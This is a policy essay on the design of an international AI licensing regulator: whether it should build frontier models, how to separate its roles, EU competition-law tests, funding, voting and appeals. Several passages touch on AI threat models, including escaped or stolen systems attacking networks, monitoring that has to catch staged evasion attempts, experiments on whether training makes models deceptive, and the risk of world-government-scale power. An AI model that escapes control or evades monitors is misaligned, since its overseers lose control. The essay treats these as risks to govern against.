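Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, took a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed that the Authority would own or manage all dangerous activities and license the rest. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, partly because this would add to its legal power.

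Baruch's main change to the Acheson-Lilienthal report concerned enforcement, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The report had deliberately omitted punishment to avoid suggesting that the Americans mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted swift penalties that no country could veto, including penalties for running a dangerous project without a licence.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and discussing enforcement later. Kihss (1946) reported for the New York Herald Tribune that the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union had a veto there, so it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The International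 Atomic Energy Agency, which followed in 1957, was much weaker than the Authority would have been, as the online post *you need to know about the baruch plan* points out.

The Baruch Plan probably never had much chance. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By mid-1946 the American government had also lost whatever hope it had in international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

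Those causes had little to do with whether a regulator should also build. Nobody found out whether the Authority's engineers would have caught more evasion than ordinary inspectors, or whether they would have treated licensees fairly. Lilienthal's group recognized that the Authority would have to both promote atomic energy and keep it safe, and they believed a careful charter could make both aims concrete. The US Atomic Energy Commission gives some reason to doubt that, because its developers cancelled experiments that its licensing staff needed.

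AI also differs from atomic energy in ways that make the plan harder to copy. Private companies do most of the development, and their work is harder for outsiders to verify. International agreement may also be harder to reach. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, contrasts the unified response to Hiroshima with the lack of international consensus on the risks of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons gain a country little more once it can retaliate after an attack, whereas the strategic value of AI has no obvious plateau. A regulator that tried to lead the world in AI might therefore never be able to stop building frontier models, even though an atomic authority might eventually have learned most of what it needed to know about bombs.

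### Four objections and their replies

The regulator might join the race it was created to control. Suppose it always wants a model trained with three times as much compute as any licensee's, which is the smaller of two multiples that Forethought's note suggests for the project it proposes. If licensees may train with up to 10^27 FLOP, the regulator needs 3 x 10^27. If it lets one of them use 10^28, it needs 3 x 10^28. Allowing the larger run makes the regulator's own next run about ten times as expensive, which gives it a reason other than safety to refuse.

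MacAskill accepts that larger runs would speed up AI development, but he would gladly have AGI arrive earlier if its developers had more control, including the ability to stop and start. This is a reasonable reply for a monopoly, whose lead gives it time to pause. After conversion, however, if the regulator paused its own work, its licensees would carry on unless it also suspended their licences, which it could do without having a model at all.

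A second objection is that the regulator's model would be another target for theft. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no AI company in 2024 met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a capable state. Suppose each of four licensees has a 5% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18.5%. Adding the regulator's own laboratory, with the same security, would raise it to 22.6%.

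A research laboratory has no customers, so it could stay offline and might be much more secure. If its annual risk of theft were only 1%, the total would rise to just 19.4%. That is a good reply for the research option but a weak one for selling access, because customers have to reach the model. This reply also leaves out how much harm each theft would do. If the regulator had the best model in the world, thieves would try harder to steal it and could do more with it.

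The regulator would also face pressure to deploy what it built. If 15 member states split the cost of a $6.6 billion training run equally, each would pay $440 million. Their legislators would soon ask why a model that might help discover medicines was kept in a sealed building. The regulator might make an exception for hospitals, then for members' own ministries, and gradually turn from a research laboratory into a supplier.

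However, the pressure to deploy should be weaker after conversion than during the monopoly. If licensees already sell models of similar ability, the public loses little when the regulator doesn't release its own. The charter could also require the laboratory to delete a model's weights after a fixed period, which would remove the temptation to deploy it and the risk of theft.

The most serious objection is that a body that had the best AI system and the power to refuse everyone else permission to build a better one might keep its lead indefinitely. MacAskill counts the concentration of power among his main hesitations about an international project, even one that never becomes a regulator.

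The 1946 plans dealt with a similar worry by spreading atomic plants and stockpiles around the world. If one government seized those on its territory, others would still have their own. Doing the same with AI would put a full copy of the weights in every country, and each copy would be a target for thieves. Forethought's draft instead proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members, if this is technically feasible. At least six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. This would make it harder for one country to take over the project, but it restricts only the use of the model. The members could still refuse every competitor a licence without decrypting the weights.

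### A frontier system in reserve

The argument for a reserve is that a dangerous AI system, perhaps stolen, escaped or built outside the treaty, might attack faster than people could respond. Defenders might then need a system at least as capable to find and repair the weaknesses the attacking system was using and track down its copies. If only companies had such systems, the regulator would depend on their help during an attack.

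An AI reserve would go further than the Baruch Plan because it would be a working system that the regulator could use. The plan would have had the Authority know more about bombs than anyone else, but Baruch did not propose that it keep bombs to use against violators.

A frontier model held in reserve would help only where greater capability solves the problem. It might repair software quickly, but it could not take back published weights, and it might do little against a virus that had already begun to spread. It would also go out of date. If the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every four months, a year-old reserve model could face systems able to complete tasks eight times as long as it can.

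The six governments might also take too long to decide to use the regulator's model. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into the UK institute's hardest simulated network, so a week of debate would be too slow if a real network came under a similar attack. The governments could approve certain defensive uses in advance, such as repairing software, but this would weaken the control that splitting the weights is meant to provide.

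The regulator could instead require licensees to lend it their best models and chips in an emergency, and rehearse doing so with them every year. This would cost far less and would leave the regulator with no model of its own to protect. It could fail if the dangerous system came from the leading licensee and the others were well behind, or if a government blocked the loan.

A simple inequality shows what would justify a reserve. Let q be the annual chance of an emergency that the reserve would stop but borrowed models would not, and L the harm it would prevent. Let s be the annual chance that someone steals or misuses the reserve, or that it escapes, let H be the harm that would follow, and let c be its annual cost. The reserve is worth keeping if

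qL > sH + c.

If L and H are equal, the reserve has to be more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one, even if it costs nothing. If both are $1 trillion, s is 1% and c is $20 billion, q has to be above 3%. Nobody can estimate q or s with much confidence, and q should be low if emergency loans work well. But if licensees' models were unavailable or known to share a serious flaw, q could be much higher.

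### A public developer without regulatory power

Governments can pay for frontier models without also making the builder a regulator, as a recent plan for a public AI developer shows. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", which have plenty of AI talent but too little money or computing capacity to stay at the frontier alone. They would pool their computers, researchers and data to build models together.

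The partnership would have no power to license, inspect or punish other developers. The licences in the blueprint are technology licences, which would give members access to the partnership's own models. Abecassis and colleagues say members would become "rule-makers", by which they mean that good models would strengthen those countries in negotiations. They also hope other developers would behave more responsibly to compete for the same researchers.

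The blueprint is therefore an example of building and selling without the conflict of interest, as is the separate allied partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

The blueprint also shows why a public developer would find it hard to withhold its models. The blueprint promises members cheaper AI for their industries, stronger armed forces and less dependence on foreign suppliers, and members would have to use the models to get any of these benefits.

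A consortium without the United States might also struggle to stay at the frontier. In October 2025 the other G7 countries together had computing capacity equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. The European Union planned five large sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but American capacity would presumably grow too. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership could have influence without leading. That may be true in diplomacy, but a reserve system would have to match whatever it was defending against.

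Their evidence on recruitment is also weaker than it first appears. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and they hope to "call home" many of those who have left. But the count includes people who settled in the United States long ago, and those who left may not want to return. Their hope does resemble the Acheson-Lilienthal report's argument that people would more readily join an organisation that built things than one that only inspected.

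### Comparing the options

The options differ most clearly in cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, growing about 2.4 times a year. They project that the leading cluster of chips would cost $20.6 billion to build by 2028. They warn that their method has significant limitations, and other forecasts are much higher. Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, and Forethought's note forecasts that the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

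Matching an older model costs far less than building a frontier one. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the regulator could match the $1.1 billion model from 2026 in 2028 with a ninth of the compute, for about $120 million at unchanged chip prices. That is less than a fiftieth of the projected cost of that year's leading training run.

| Option | Expertise gained | Conflict with licensing | Added security risk | Cost of one run in 2028 |
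|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop building | Least, and dependent on access to licensees' models | Lowest | None from its own weights | None |
| Build test models | Practice in training models and planting faults | Low | Low, since better models exist elsewhere | About $120 million for a model two years behind |
| Build for research | Direct experience of frontier training | Moderate, since staff may favour their own methods | High, but the laboratory can stay offline | About $6.6 billion |
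| Keep a reserve | High, as long as the system stays current | High, since the regulator has to keep up with its licensees or stay ahead | Probably the highest, since the system must always be ready | About $20 billion at three times the leading run |
| Build and sell | High, including experience of how customers misuse models | Highest | High, since customers need access | About $6.6 billion, partly recovered from sales |

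Building test models looks like the best of these options, provided that licensees must give the regulator access to their frontier models. It would keep the regulator's staff in practice and let them check whether an audit finds faults they planted. The regulator would also have little to sell and little reason to envy an applicant.

Stopping altogether comes a fairly close second, and might be better if contractors could build the test models as well as the regulator could. A frontier research laboratory comes third because it costs so much more and its advantages are uncertain. The reserve ranks below it, mainly because it would put so much power in one body. Selling comes last. It would let the regulator learn from its own customers, but licensees' incident reports could teach it most of the same things without making it compete with the licensees.

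The weakness of the first choice is that it may make staff harder to recruit and keep. Someone who used to train the most capable models may not want to spend her career building models that are two years behind the frontier. If the regulator's best people kept leaving for this reason, the 1946 argument would become much stronger, and a small frontier laboratory might be worth its cost.

### Facts that would change the ranking

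The case for a research laboratory depends on whether safety research requires training frontier models or only studying them. The regulator can test finished systems with access to licensees' models, but it needs to train models when an experiment changes how they are trained. To find out whether a training method makes models deceptive, for example, it might train two models that differ only in whether that method was used. In 2028 the pair would cost about $13 billion at the frontier but $240 million if both models were two years behind it.

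A cheaper experiment on smaller models is enough if its results also hold for larger ones. The regulator could check this by recording predictions based on its test models before each licensee's training run and comparing them with the results. If 18 out of 20 predictions were right, the regulator would have little reason to build frontier models. If only 10 were right, the case for a research laboratory would be much stronger. Even then, the regulator could first try requiring licensees to run the comparisons as a condition of their licences.

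The ranking also depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Abecassis and colleagues warn that if the leading systems can match or surpass the best AI researchers, countries that rely on weaker models will fall further behind. A regulator could fall behind its licensees in the same way. If AI tripled the speed of their research, they would make what used to be a year's progress in four months, and the regulator could hardly keep its tests current without similar tools. It could get these tools from licensees if the licence covered the models they use internally as well as those they sell.

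Faster AI-driven research would also make a lead more valuable. This would strengthen the case that someone should have a reserve system, which would be more useful against an opponent that was improving quickly. But giving that system to the body that issues licences would become more dangerous, because a regulator four months ahead of its licensees would have the equivalent of a year's lead at the old pace, and could extend it by delaying a few licences.

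Finally, whether the regulator should keep building depends heavily on how many frontier developers stay outside the licensing system. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It also warns that the problems of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. If a large country were training frontier models in secret, access to licensees' models might reveal little about the secret ones. The regulator might then have to build its own models to know what to look for, as Lilienthal's group argued about hidden factories. If every serious developer held a licence and accepted inspections, the regulator could learn most of this from them.

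## Separating the two roles and controlling the regulator

Member states might want the laboratory to keep building frontier models after the monopoly ended, or might need a few years to find a buyer for it. Either way, they would have to decide how far to separate it from the regulator.

Jamison (2013), writing about American telecom reform, ranks the options for separation from mildest to most severe. The mildest is accounting separation, in which one company runs both its monopoly and its competitive business but keeps separate accounts for them. Under functional separation, it also runs the two operations separately. The next step is to put them in separate subsidiaries. The most severe option is to break the company up and ban the parts from re-entering each other's markets. After the break-up of AT&T, for example, its former regional companies could not offer long-distance calls between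 regions. An AI consortium could go further and have a second authority decide on its former laboratory's licences.

| Degree of separation | Staff and command | Weights and compute | Confidential filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | One director; anyone may do both jobs | Shared, with each side charged for its use | Model builders may see them |
| Functional separation | Two staffs under one director | Builders hold the weights; reviewers get test access and their own chips | On a network that builders can't reach |
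| Separate legal bodies | Two directors, appointed and funded by one council | The laboratory owns the weights; each body owns its chips | The regulator holds them under its own secrecy rules |
| Separate ownership | No shared director, council or shareholders | The buyer gets the weights, under licence conditions | The laboratory has the same rights as any licensee |
| Second authority | New staff, mostly from outside the consortium, license the former laboratory | The authority tests the laboratory's models on chips it controls | The authority holds the laboratory's filings, and the regulator holds everyone else's |

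Separate accounts would leave all five conflicts described earlier in place. If a researcher spends 30% of her time on licence applications, 30% of her salary can be charged to the regulator, but that doesn't stop her from using what she learned from a rival's filing in her development work. Functional separation protects filings much better, but the director still needs the laboratory to succeed and could delay a rival's application just by moving reviewers to other work.

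The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Structural Separation in Regulated Industries* (2001) explains why these milder forms often disappoint. Some policies limit a company's ability to restrict its rivals, while others remove its incentive to do so. Separate accounts or functional separation may leave the incentive in place. The OECD also counts legal entities as one firm if they are linked closely enough, for example by shared ownership. By the same reasoning, a laboratory and a regulator under one council might still behave like one organisation. Even if their directors could refuse each other's requests, a council that wanted income from the laboratory could cut the regulator's budget or appoint a friendly head.

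Selling the laboratory removes the financial motive if the member states keep no shares, but the regulator's staff would still be attached to methods and models they helped develop. This is the main reason to have a second authority license the laboratory. It would apply the same published standards, but its staff would have no past work to defend. With only one licensee, the second authority might grow too close to that company or lose its skills between applications. To reduce these risks, it could also recheck a random tenth of the regulator's other decisions.

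The users of a service can also own it jointly. *Structural Separation in Telecommunications* (Henderson, 2013) gives the example of major airlines jointly owning the body that allocates take-off and landing slots at large European airports. AI licensees could own a testing laboratory in the same way. This might stop one company from using the tests against another, but all the owners would benefit from easy tests, so joint ownership would be a poor way to protect the public.

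The OECD advises governments to weigh the drawbacks of separation against its benefits. Reviewers could no longer easily ask a builder about a strange result, and the move would distract everyone for months. Separation still seems worthwhile when an error could be irreversible. The consortium could introduce functional separation within weeks and create separate legal bodies within a year. The second authority would be most useful before the sale and for a few years after it. The treaty should also ban the regulator from training frontier models, and require as large a majority to reunite the two bodies as it took to separate them. The US Interior Department, by contrast, was able to recombine offshore leasing and safety on its own.

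### The legal test for keeping both roles

European competition law has a test for bodies that approve their own competitors, which comes from a case about motorcycle racing. In Greece, anyone else who wanted to organise a race needed the consent of ELPA, an automobile club that organised its own races without needing consent. MOTOE, a non-profit association, applied to hold some events and never got consent. The case note *Case C-49/07, Motosykletistiki Omospondia Ellados NPID (MOTOE) v. Elliniko Dimosio* describes how the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the arrangement in 2008. The court found it enough that Greek law created a risk of abuse, with no restrictions, obligations or review to control it, and didn't require proof that ELPA had abused its power.

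ELPA was also a non-profit body, but the court treated it as a business because it organised and marketed events. An AI consortium that sold models could therefore expect similar treatment, whatever its legal form. The court's adviser, Advocate General Kokott, accepted that ELPA could have objective reasons to refuse consent, such as safety.

The court set out the test in more detail in a football dispute. FIFA and UEFA, the world and European governing bodies, run international club competitions and also decide whether anyone else may start one. Clubs that joined an unapproved competition risked exclusion, and their players risked bans. The company behind a proposed European Super League challenged these rules in a Madrid court, which asked the EU court for guidance.

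The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023), accepted that football needs some approval rules, partly to coordinate the match calendar. But when a body also competes with the applicants, its rules must be transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. In practice this means that:

- The body must publish precise criteria before it applies them, so that a court can review its decisions.
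- It must set time limits that don't keep rivals out of the market.
- It may not ask more of rivals than of itself. Even an identical requirement is discriminatory if outsiders could hardly ever meet it.
- Its penalties must reflect the nature, length and seriousness of each violation.

This seems more lenient than the court's ruling on Belgium's telephone monopoly, which indicated that an independent body should approve rivals' equipment. UEFA has kept both of its roles. In October 2025 a Madrid appeal court upheld the finding that UEFA and FIFA had abused their position, according to Football Legal's *Madrid Court of Appeal, 29 October 2025, no. 612/2024*, although the losing side could still appeal to Spain's Supreme Court. UEFA replied that its current authorisation rules, adopted in 2022 and updated in 2024, remained in force, ESPN reported.

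Lawyers are less sure how far the test applies beyond sport. Bird & Bird expects it to apply in other sectors where an organisation has a regulatory role (*Spanish court confirms the CJEU conclusions in the European Super League case*, 2024), while Stibbe leaves the question open (*European Court of Justice plays hardball in Sports rulings*). Even if a consortium were immune from EU law, its members could write the same test into its treaty.

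### A refused licence under this test

Suppose the consortium keeps its laboratory and refuses a licence to a French company because the company's monitoring is too weak. The consortium's published standard requires monitoring to catch at least 95% of 200 staged attempts to evade it. The company's monitoring caught 183, or 91.5%.

The refusal is discriminatory because the consortium held a rival to a rule that it waived for itself. The consortium had published a measurable standard in advance and the company missed it, which would otherwise seem a sound reason to refuse a licence. But the company then learns that the consortium's own laboratory also missed the standard, catching 188 attempts (94%), and still got a licence. The gap between the company's 91.5% and the laboratory's 94% could easily be due to chance, so it hardly justifies treating them differently.

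Other facts could make the refusal unlawful even if the laboratory had scored 99%. The rules might have required applicants to run the test in a sealed facility when the consortium owned the only one and had booked it for a year. The consortium might have promised a decision in 90 days but restarted the clock each time it asked for more evidence. Or it might have banned the laboratory for life for starting a small test run a week early, when a fine would have been enough.

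Winning the case would not entitle the company to a licence. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in its press release on the football case that its ruling did not mean a project like the Super League must be approved. The consortium would have to reconsider the application under proper rules, and would probably have to review its own laboratory's licence too. The company should have to wait for the new decision, because its model could be unsafe even if the refusal was unlawful.

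The test works less well for dangers that nobody foresaw. If reviewers discover a new kind of deception that no published criterion covers, they need to be able to refuse the model. The consortium could publish a general rule that applicants must control newly discovered hazards. Whenever it used the rule, it would have to describe the hazard, check its own models for it immediately and give the applicant time to respond. But the more a dual-role regulator relies on such a rule, the harder it becomes for a court to rule out bias. AI licensing will need a lot of discretion, and a separated regulator could safely have more of it, which is a strong reason to separate the roles.

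### Who pays for the regulator

A separated regulator no longer has a laboratory to protect, but it still needs money. Suppose it costs $300 million a year.

If states fund the regulator, the largest contributor can threaten to withhold its share. Under the weights in Forethought's draft treaty, the United States would pay 52% of a $300 million budget, or $156 million, so the regulator could lose about half its income if the United States refused to pay. If ten licensees pay equal fees instead, each contributes $30 million, and the regulator loses a tenth of its income whenever it withdraws a licence. A company could also pay late or too little, as Intelsat did with ITSO. Charging applicants the same fee whether they succeed or fail removes the financial reward for approving them, but the regulator still loses income when a licensee closes.

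An endowment would protect the regulator from both groups. If the regulator spent 4% of it a year, the endowment would need to be $7.5 billion, a little more than the projected cost of one leading training run in 2028. Member states should pay this in before they sell the laboratory and keep the proceeds of the sale themselves, so that the regulator has no interest in a high price. However, an endowed regulator could ignore fair criticism of its spending, and its income wouldn't grow if applications suddenly tripled.

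A mixture of endowment and fees seems best. An endowment of $5 billion would provide $200 million a year for inspectors, appeals and emergencies, and fees would cover the other $100 million of the regulator's budget. If a company that paid 30% of the fees stopped paying, the regulator would lose only a tenth of its budget.

### Votes and fixed terms

The member states' council should appoint the regulator's leaders, approve its budget and set its general aims, but it should not vote on individual licences. Otherwise, governments would trade approval of one country's company for approval of another's.

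Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for weighted votes in an AGI project, because one vote per country would give people in small countries far more power than people in large ones. It also argues for fixing the weights, so that no country can gain votes through rapid population growth, which might include digital citizens. A licensing council should fix them too, because if votes followed a country's share of the AI industry, every licence its companies won would help them win more. Fixed weights will eventually become unfair, though, so the treaty should set a date for renegotiating them.

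Under weighted voting alone, a country with 52% of the votes could choose the regulator's head by itself. The treaty could instead require two-thirds of the weighted votes and a majority of countries for the appointment. Neither the United States nor the other members could then appoint anyone alone, but either could block an appointment. A deputy agreed in advance should take over during a deadlock, so that nobody gains by leaving the post empty.

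Five commissioners could make the final decisions on licences together. Each would serve a single five-year term, with one leaving every year, so a group of governments would need at least two years to replace a majority. Since commissioners could not serve again, they would have less reason to please whoever had appointed them. Longer terms would protect them more, but their knowledge of the technology would become more outdated. The council should be able to remove a commissioner only for reasons listed in the treaty, such as taking money from a licensee, and only after a hearing.

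Commissioners should also wait two years before working for a licensee, rather than the one year suggested earlier for ordinary reviewers, because a single commissioner's vote can be worth billions of dollars to a company.

### When the experts all know one another

After a monopoly, officials' past jobs may matter as much as the more usual worry, their hopes of working for the industry later, because nearly every expert in frontier training will have worked in the same laboratory. A reviewer might have to judge a company founded by the person who trained her. She may have good reason to trust his assurances, since she has seen his work, but she would be harder on a stranger with equally good evidence.

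The regulator could bar reviewers who had been on the same team as an applicant within the previous three years. Barring anyone who had ever worked with an applicant would leave hardly any reviewers. For the former laboratory's applications, the regulator would need reviewers from outside the consortium. If 20 of its 100 reviewers came from outside and each review took ten people, they could handle two such applications at once. The second authority could review these applications itself or borrow the same people.

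The regulator could also measure favouritism by giving reviewers 40 short extracts from invented safety cases, half attributed at random to a former colleague's company and half to a stranger's. If reviewers accepted 15 of the 20 from the former colleague and only 6 from the stranger, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Real applications are longer, and reviewers might guess that the extracts were fake, so finding no favouritism would be only mildly reassuring.

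This wouldn't reveal a blind spot that everyone shared. If the consortium had taught all its staff that a certain monitoring method was reliable, the staff would accept it from friends and strangers alike. The regulator should therefore hire some people from fields such as computer security and aviation safety, and let them require an explanation before it grants a licence.

### Reasons and appeals

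A company that is refused a licence has good reason to appeal, but one that gets a lenient licence doesn't. Suppose the regulator refuses 20 applications and grants 80, and an appeal body overturns five of the refusals. Nobody has checked the 80 approvals, so the appeals can only make the system more permissive, even if the regulator also made errors in its approvals.

The regulator should publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals. A public safety advocate, with access to the full files, could then challenge approvals before the same appeal body. Rivals should be able to send the advocate evidence but not bring challenges themselves, because they would be tempted to use them to delay competitors.

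Some of the evidence would have to stay secret even from the company. British courts already deal with secret evidence in some deportation cases by appointing a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who argues for the person facing deportation. After seeing the secret material, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission, which makes it hard to find out whether the evidence has an innocent explanation. An AI company might face the same problem, because its engineers may be the only people who know why a test went wrong.

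An AI appeal panel could partly solve this if it had two judges and a technical expert, all with clearance, and its own computers to rerun the disputed test. The regulator would have to give the company a summary of the evidence detailed enough to answer. If a summary would reveal too much, the panel could let one cleared engineer from the company see the evidence on secure premises. It could cancel a decision and order a new one within 60 days, but it should not issue licences itself, because it would not have reviewed the whole application.

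### One regulator or several

A single world regulator could become dangerously powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a large enough intelligence explosion could turn the first AGI project into a de facto world government. Because of this risk, Forethought favours control by several democratic governments under a time-limited arrangement, though it calls these conclusions weakly held. Its argument concerns a project with its own AGI, which a separated regulator wouldn't have. But a regulator could still give one developer that much power by approving only that developer's systems.

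Several regulators would let a company escape a biased one, but they would also let a company with a dangerous system keep applying until one approved it. Suppose each of five regulators wrongly approves 10% of dangerous systems, and they judge independently. If a company needs only one licence to train, the chance that at least one regulator approves a dangerous system is 1 - 0.9^5, or about 41%, even if none of them is trying to be lax. The risk increases if governments compete to attract AI companies, because each regulator will come under pressure to match the most lenient. Several regulators would reduce wrongful refusals, but a wrongful refusal is easier to fix than a model's escape.

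For the few largest training runs, one regulator therefore looks safer, provided that it has little other power. It should have no frontier models to use and no police, and a separate body should hear appeals. National regulators could license everything smaller. If only one company held a frontier licence for more than a year, the council should have to investigate why. The regulator's mandate could also expire after ten years unless members renewed it. If the mandate expired, the licensing laws would have to stay in force, with the second authority running them temporarily. Otherwise, a government that wanted no rules could end them by blocking renewal.

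### States without independent agencies

Critics object that some political systems can't provide the independent national regulators that many licensing plans assume. In China, for example, regulators work within ministries led by the Communist Party and face pressure from the central government, local officials and favoured companies. A treaty could require a formally independent agency, but the same people could still give it orders.

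China's civil nuclear industry suggests a partial answer. Its nuclear agencies aren't independent of the government either, but they have technical expertise and work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty could likewise rely on results that outsiders can check, such as chip counts, training logs and repeated tests. It would also need inspectors who could bypass local officials. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own teams.

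China's central inspectors helped because the central government wanted cleaner air. If the government wanted to keep an AI project secret, international inspectors would have to find it despite the government's opposition, and software is much easier to hide than a reactor. The objection therefore counts heavily against relying on national regulators alone, and less against direct international licensing with access to data centres. It also applies outside China. In 2025 the US president dismissed a nuclear commissioner, which shows that an agency's legal independence can be weaker than it looks.

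### From the first appointment to the first outside licence

If member states agree in early 2035 to end the monopoly, the schedule below would put the regulator in place before competition begins, the order that the telecom evidence favours. The ban on outside training would remain until the licensing laws can replace it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2035 | The council appoints the regulator's head and five commissioners. Filings, staff and chips for licensing move behind a functional separation. |
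| 1 September 2035 | The laboratory becomes a separate legal body. Every employee has chosen one side, and the endowment is in place. |
| 1 March 2036 | The second authority and the appeal body open. The regulator publishes draft standards for comment. |
| 1 September 2036 | The regulator publishes its final standards and rehearses with invented applications, some containing hidden faults. |
| 1 January 2037 | The amended treaty and national licensing laws take effect together. Outside companies apply to the regulator, and the laboratory applies to the second authority. |
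| 1 October 2037 | Both authorities announce their first decisions on the same day and draw lots for starting dates. |
| 1 November 2037 | After 30 days for urgent challenges, the first outside licence takes effect. |

The nine months allowed for reviews match the earlier example of 30 applications and 100 reviewers. The riskiest date is 1 January 2037, because it depends on national legislatures. To avoid a delay like INTELSAT's, members should start ratifying as soon as they reach agreement. They could sell the laboratory in 2038 or later, once buyers had seen how the regulator treated it.

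Any delay would benefit the laboratory by extending its monopoly. The council could remove that advantage by forbidding the laboratory to start new frontier runs after 1 January 2037, whether or not the regulator was ready. The laboratory's managers would then have as much reason as the outside applicants to want the first licences issued on time.
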